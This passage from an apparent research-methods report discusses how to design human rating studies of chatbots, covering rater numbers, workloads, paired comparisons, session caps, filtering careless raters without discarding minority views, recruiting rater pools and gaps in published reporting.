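| 200 | 60 | 2 | 0.7 points | $12,000 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 points | $66,000 |

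With 20 raters, almost all the uncertainty comes from which 20 people took part. Doubling the number of ratings would add 20 hours to each person's work and leave the standard error at 2.2.

A standard formula from survey sampling gives the workload that buys the most precision for the money:

ratings per rater = √((cost per rater / cost per rating) × (noise variance / rater variance))

Here the formula gives a best workload of √(60 × 4), or about 15. If training costs $300 a person instead of $30, the best workload rises to 49. Projects with long guidelines therefore have a good financial reason to give each rater more work. But fatigue becomes a concern at heavier workloads, and the formula ignores it, so the best workload is probably somewhat lighter.

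Raters seldom share the work equally. Beck cites a language dataset in which an eighth of the contributors produced around 90% of the data. If 200 raters divided 12,000 ratings that way, the standard error would be 1.8 points, about the same as with 31 raters who shared the work equally. A limit on ratings per person prevents this if enough other raters are available.

The number of raters matters even more when comparing countries. With 20 raters split evenly across four countries, each country has only five, and the difference between two countries has a standard error of 6.3 points. With 50 raters per country, the standard error is 2.1 points.

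### When every rater judges both systems

Companies often care more about the difference between two chatbots' scores than about either score alone. If half of the raters score only chatbot A and the other half only chatbot B, the difference has a standard error of 4.5 points with 20 raters and 1.5 with 200. If every rater scores both, a harsh rater lowers both averages equally, which leaves the difference unchanged. The remaining noise gives a standard error of about 0.4 points with either 20 or 200 raters.

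Disagreement about which system is better doesn't cancel. Suppose that the gap between A and B varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 4 points. With 6,000 ratings of each system, the standard error is

√(4² / R + 20² / 6,000 + 20² / 6,000)

which is 0.97 points for 20 raters and 0.46 for 200. If people from different cultures favour different systems, they add to this variation, so a small panel is still risky even when everyone rates both.

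Good evidence supports having the same person rate competing systems. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) tested this with machine translation. When one rater judged every system's translation of a given text, English-to-German rankings were about twice as stable as when translations were assigned to raters without grouping them by source text.

The evidence on how to divide work among raters is mixed. Rankings were more stable with equal workloads for English-to-German translation, but with very unequal workloads for English-to-Chinese. The paper attributes the Chinese result to noise from differences between raters, and still recommends equal workloads along with steps to make raters behave more alike. That advice is sensible for marking translation errors, but in a study of cultural background, making raters behave more alike could erase the differences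 the study is meant to find.

### How many ratings a comparison needs

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) explains that the number of judgements needed to detect a preference grows with the inverse square of its distance from 50%. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real preference, the number is roughly

2 / (distance from 50%)²

Detecting a 60% preference takes about 200 independent judgements, a 55% preference about 800, and a 51% preference about 20,000. In the earlier coin-flip example, fatigue shrank a 60% preference to 55%, so the study would need four times as many judgements. Shorter sessions can therefore offset some of the extra recruitment they require, because less fatigue means fewer judgements are needed.

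These figures are too low if the judgements aren't independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings. They compared a simulated model that answered like the human raters with one whose answers they had partly randomised, then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to detect the difference.

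One of their datasets contained social media comments in batches of 20, with the same people rating everything in a batch. When the researchers ignored the batching, 500 ratings were enough on most measures. When they accounted for it, they needed 1,000 to 2,500. They tried only a few sizes, with nothing between 1,000 and 2,500, so the reported fivefold increase on some measures could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. Even so, a study that gives each small group of raters its own batch will probably need more ratings.

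The best number of raters per item depends on the purpose of the study. Pandita and colleagues found that one rating per item was most efficient for measuring whether a model matched the most popular label on those comments, but that 100 was often best for measuring how well it matched the spread of opinion in DICES. At 100 ratings per conversation, a budget of 1,000 ratings would cover only ten conversations, far too few to represent the ways a chatbot can cause harm.

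### What each safeguard can fix

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random order for each rater | Drift, first-label anchoring and neighbouring items favouring one system | A shift in everyone's average |
| Both systems rated in the same hours and days | Differences between shifts, days or raters' circumstances | Absolute scores that depend on the day |
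| Repeated items | Unnoticed changes in a rater's standards | A shortcut that a rater uses every time |
| Known-answer items | Clicking without reading or checking | Differences in taste |
| Breaks and session caps | Fatigue from the rating work | Fatigue from another job |
| Logged timestamps | Confusion between workload and other causes of change | Pauses that could be rest or fact-checking |
| Position in the session as a model term | Steady drift | Random carelessness |

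The drift at Bing and the sequence effects in translation ratings are good evidence for showing items in random order. Beck points out that random order conflicts with active learning, in which a model repeatedly selects the item that would improve it most. If the model leaves the most ambiguous items until the end, raters will look less reliable late in the task even if they are not tired. A compromise is to let the model select a few hundred items at a time and shuffle them.

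If ratings are timestamped, researchers can estimate drift using the kind of model used for Bing's raters, with an added term for the system being rated. The estimate is useful only if raters saw both systems, A and B, throughout the session. If they rated all of A's answers in the first hour and all of B's in the second, a one-point rise could come from drift or from B being better, and researchers could not tell which, whatever model they used. In an international study, the model should also let drift vary by country, because raters in one country may tire faster or work longer shifts.

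Studies that repeated items have found very different results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of paired AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again with the order swapped. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. This is limited evidence of consistency, because two different people also came within one point of each other about 80% of the time.

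*How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) found that experts looking for errors in spoken descriptions of video were much less consistent. When they judged 90 descriptions a second time, kappa between their first and second judgements of the more common errors ranged from 0.19 for missing names to 0.66 for wording borrowed from English. Whether a name is missing is hardly a matter of taste, so many of the changes in judgement probably came from oversights.

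When items are repeated, a rater may remember the earlier answer. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes checking instead whether a rater's choices are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This check is weak with few items, since a rater who flips a coin will pass on three-quarters of triples on average. It also can't detect a rater who always picks the longer answer, because those choices are always transitive.

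Known-answer items can catch raters who take that shortcut if some of the longer answers contain obvious errors. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) describes such items as a common way to flag crowdworkers who give too many wrong responses. Ten items are enough for a rough check. With two options per question and a pass mark of eight out of ten, a rater who guesses at random passes about 5% of the time, and a rater who is 95% accurate fails about 1% of the time.

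### Session caps are mostly custom

The TOEFL experiment is still the best evidence for shorter sessions, but its two-hour sessions aren't necessarily right for chatbot answers. Researchers who study video and audio quality have used a wide range of caps:

| Study | Material | Cap | Break |
|---|---|---:|---|
| *A time-scale modification dataset with subjective quality labels* (2020) | Audio | 20 minutes | As long as the session |
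| *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* (2020) | Video | 25 minutes | Not specified |
| *A Subjective and Objective Study of Space-Time Subsampled Video Quality* (2021) | Video | 30 minutes | At least 24 hours |
| *Assessing Visual Quality of Omnidirectional Videos* (2017) | 360-degree video | 30 minutes | At least 3 minutes |
| *Cumulative Quality Modeling for HTTP Adaptive Streaming* (2019) | Video | 90 minutes | Until another day |

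These limits are precautions, and none came from comparing people's accuracy in shorter and longer sessions. Two were set for reasons that have little to do with reading chatbot answers. The audio researchers cut their sessions from 100 files to 60 after participants commented on the length. The 360-degree study took its cap from the low end of a recommendation for ordinary video, because headsets can cause eye strain and motion sickness.

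A cap on chatbot rating sessions should be in minutes rather than items. A half-hour session fits 15 short answers at two minutes each, but only two long answers that take 14 minutes each to check. Until someone tests different limits, a company could start with sessions of 30 to 60 minutes and shorten them if raters' accuracy on items with known answers falls towards the end.

When the work is split into sessions, a rater's standards may also change between them. The 30-minute video study included 15 hidden, undistorted reference videos in each session as a common point of comparison. In the 25-minute study, people rated ten videos from each session together in a separate experiment. Chatbot researchers could similarly repeat a few answers in every session.

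### Removing careless raters without removing dissent

Companies often look for poor raters by measuring how much each person agrees with the rest, which can undo the work of recruiting a diverse panel. Suppose the whole panel considers 70 of 100 answers safe, but a minority considers the other 30 unsafe. A careful rater from that minority agrees with the majority on 70 answers, while someone who clicks "safe" every time without reading agrees on all 100. A filter that requires 75% agreement removes the careful rater and keeps the one who didn't read the answers.

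*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on two datasets with known poor raters. One was the second part of DICES, including the 19 people its team had removed. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom had failed quality checks. One filter used each rater's average kappa with other raters, and the other two, MACE and CrowdTruth, estimated each rater's reliability in more complex ways.

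On DICES, the kappa filter and MACE classified raters best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4%. On the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. When they removed more than about 5% of raters, all three filters moved the average labels further from those of the genuine raters, even though poor raters made up 15% of one dataset and 19% of the other. Most poor raters were hard to distinguish from the rest, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer at random.

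Some of the labels for poor raters could be wrong. But the DICES team used unusual disagreement as one sign of poor work, which should have helped agreement-based filters find the same people, so the filters' weak performance is convincing.

A statistical model that includes each rater's group can help. In simulations, the model in *NUTMEG* (2025) recovered the views of both a majority and a minority that supplied only a quarter as much data. It also separated real disagreement from careless labels, while standard models classed the disagreement as poor work. But the method can still fail on items with too few minority raters, so it doesn't replace recruiting enough of them.

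Comparing raters' answers with their own earlier ones is a more direct check. A rater who disagrees with the panel but gives the same answers a week later probably means them. If the answers change, the rater is more likely to be careless, although they may just have no settled opinion. A rater who always clicks "safe" would also pass this check, so it needs to be combined with known-answer items and timing data, both of which Fleisig and colleagues recommend.

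*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a similar idea to data from raters who explained their labels and later judged whether their own explanations made sense. The paper counts a label as an error if the rater later rejects their own explanation for it, regardless of how many other people disagreed. Each rater reviewed an explanation only once, so a hasty second judgement could make a sound label look like an error.

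Checks on individual raters are more reliable when each rater does more work. If 10% of the ratings are repeats, a rater with 600 ratings provides 60 comparisons, while a rater with 60 provides only six. Suppose careful raters repeat their own answer 74% of the time, as Abercrombie and colleagues found for difficult items, and there are two possible answers. With six repeats and a pass mark of four matching answers, 19% of careful raters fail and 34% of raters who answer at random pass. With 60 repeats and a pass mark of 38, about 2% of careful raters fail and about 3% of random raters pass.

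Spreading the work among 200 people reduces fatigue but makes it harder to judge any one of them. The 1,200 repeats from the whole panel are still enough to tell whether people become less consistent late in their sessions. With light workloads, it is usually better to exclude only obviously careless raters and accept some noise, because one careless person among 200 has little influence on the result.

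### Choosing the pool

To find out whether groups differ, researchers should set quotas and recruit roughly equal numbers from each group. They need about 200 people per group to estimate the difference in opinion between two groups to within ten percentage points either way. Ten groups would require about 2,000 people, so most research teams can afford to compare only a few. To set quotas, researchers also have to decide which groups matter before they see the data.

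A representative sample is better for estimating what a whole population would prefer. Post-stratification can correct modest imbalances, but it can't make up for a missing group. Beck notes that most labelling projects don't aim to describe a population, so they may not need a representative panel. That is reasonable for a task like checking arithmetic, but a company that says "users prefer our model" is making a claim about a population and needs a sample that represents it.

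Studies of possible harms to a particular group have a strong case for recruiting its members as raters. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation system, cites a finding that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites similar differences between people with lived experience of a topic and graduate students without it. Activists may not speak for everyone in the group they defend, so a study should include several kinds of members.

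A general panel will often include too few members of the group a statement targets. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that identifies this group and predicts how its members would rate the statement. Researchers can flag items for closer review when the prediction differs from the majority rating. This is a sensible way to decide where to spend a limited recruitment budget, but predictions shouldn't replace ratings from the members themselves, especially on new kinds of content.

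Native speakers are the best choice when an answer depends on slang, irony or local custom. Beck cites a study in which models trained on native speakers' labels detected more personal attacks in Wikipedia comments than models trained on non-native speakers' labels. In another project, 48% of the people who labelled English tweets for hate speech lived in Venezuela. But many people use chatbots in a second language, and only they can say whether an answer is clear to them.

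Experts are worth paying for when a wrong answer could convince non-experts. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for programming. But expertise doesn't always help. In a study Beck describes, experts and laypeople reached similar levels of agreement when sorting occupations into categories. Because experts are scarce, projects also tend to rely on a few of them, which brings back the problem of having only 20 raters.

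Higher pay can widen any of these pools. Several studies that Beck reviews found that it brought in more work without necessarily improving the quality. Low pay may encourage rushing, since crowdworkers in one online forum considered it more acceptable to rush when a task paid badly.

### Who counts as the public

Companies sometimes say they want feedback from the public, which could mean several groups of people. Dai's essay *Who is the public?* (2026) distinguishes between a product's users, people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report an experience.

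Users' conversations show what people ask, but not why they ask or what happens afterwards. They also leave out people who are affected without using the product, such as a job applicant whose CV a recruiter enters into a chatbot. In a study, researchers can plan the sample and ask more detailed questions, but the setting is less natural. Dai notes that academic studies typically promise up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that it is unclear how this affects who takes part.

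Open reporting can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, but it can't show how common they are, because people with a complaint are more likely to report than people without one. Open reports and planned samples work best in sequence. A company could look for unexpected harms in open reports, ask the affected people to help write the test questions, and then use a planned sample to measure how widely others share their view.

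### What published studies leave out

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers report them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in 1,603 papers from leading language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. An AI model extracted the details from the papers. On a separate set of 72 tasks, it matched the researchers' agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two of the researchers matched each other.

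| Detail | Share of tasks reporting it |
|---|---:|
| How the researchers recruited raters | 90% |
| Raters' expertise | 87% |
| Total number of items | 86% |
| Total number of raters | 63% |
| Full guidelines | 34% |
| Language proficiency | 24% |
| Items per rater | 23% |
| Training | 19% |
| Country of residence | 14% |
| Gender | 6% |
| Age | 5% |
| Country of origin | 2% |
| Political orientation | 0.6% |

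Some gaps in reporting matter less than they appear to. A rater's politics is unlikely to affect how they label verbs, and readers can sometimes calculate the number of items per rater from other figures. The figure for items per rater is also rough, because the researchers and the AI model often disagreed about it. A study's team may have trained the raters or asked their age without reporting it.

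Studies that evaluated AI models reported less than studies that built datasets, even though ratings may be the only evidence for the claim that a model is better. Reporting improved over the period, but the improvement slowed after 2022, when the venues introduced a checklist asking authors about their data and raters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist caused a large immediate improvement.

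The audit's 26 categories include the number of items per rater but not session length, breaks or timestamps, so a paper could get a perfect reporting score even if it omits how many hours a day its raters worked.
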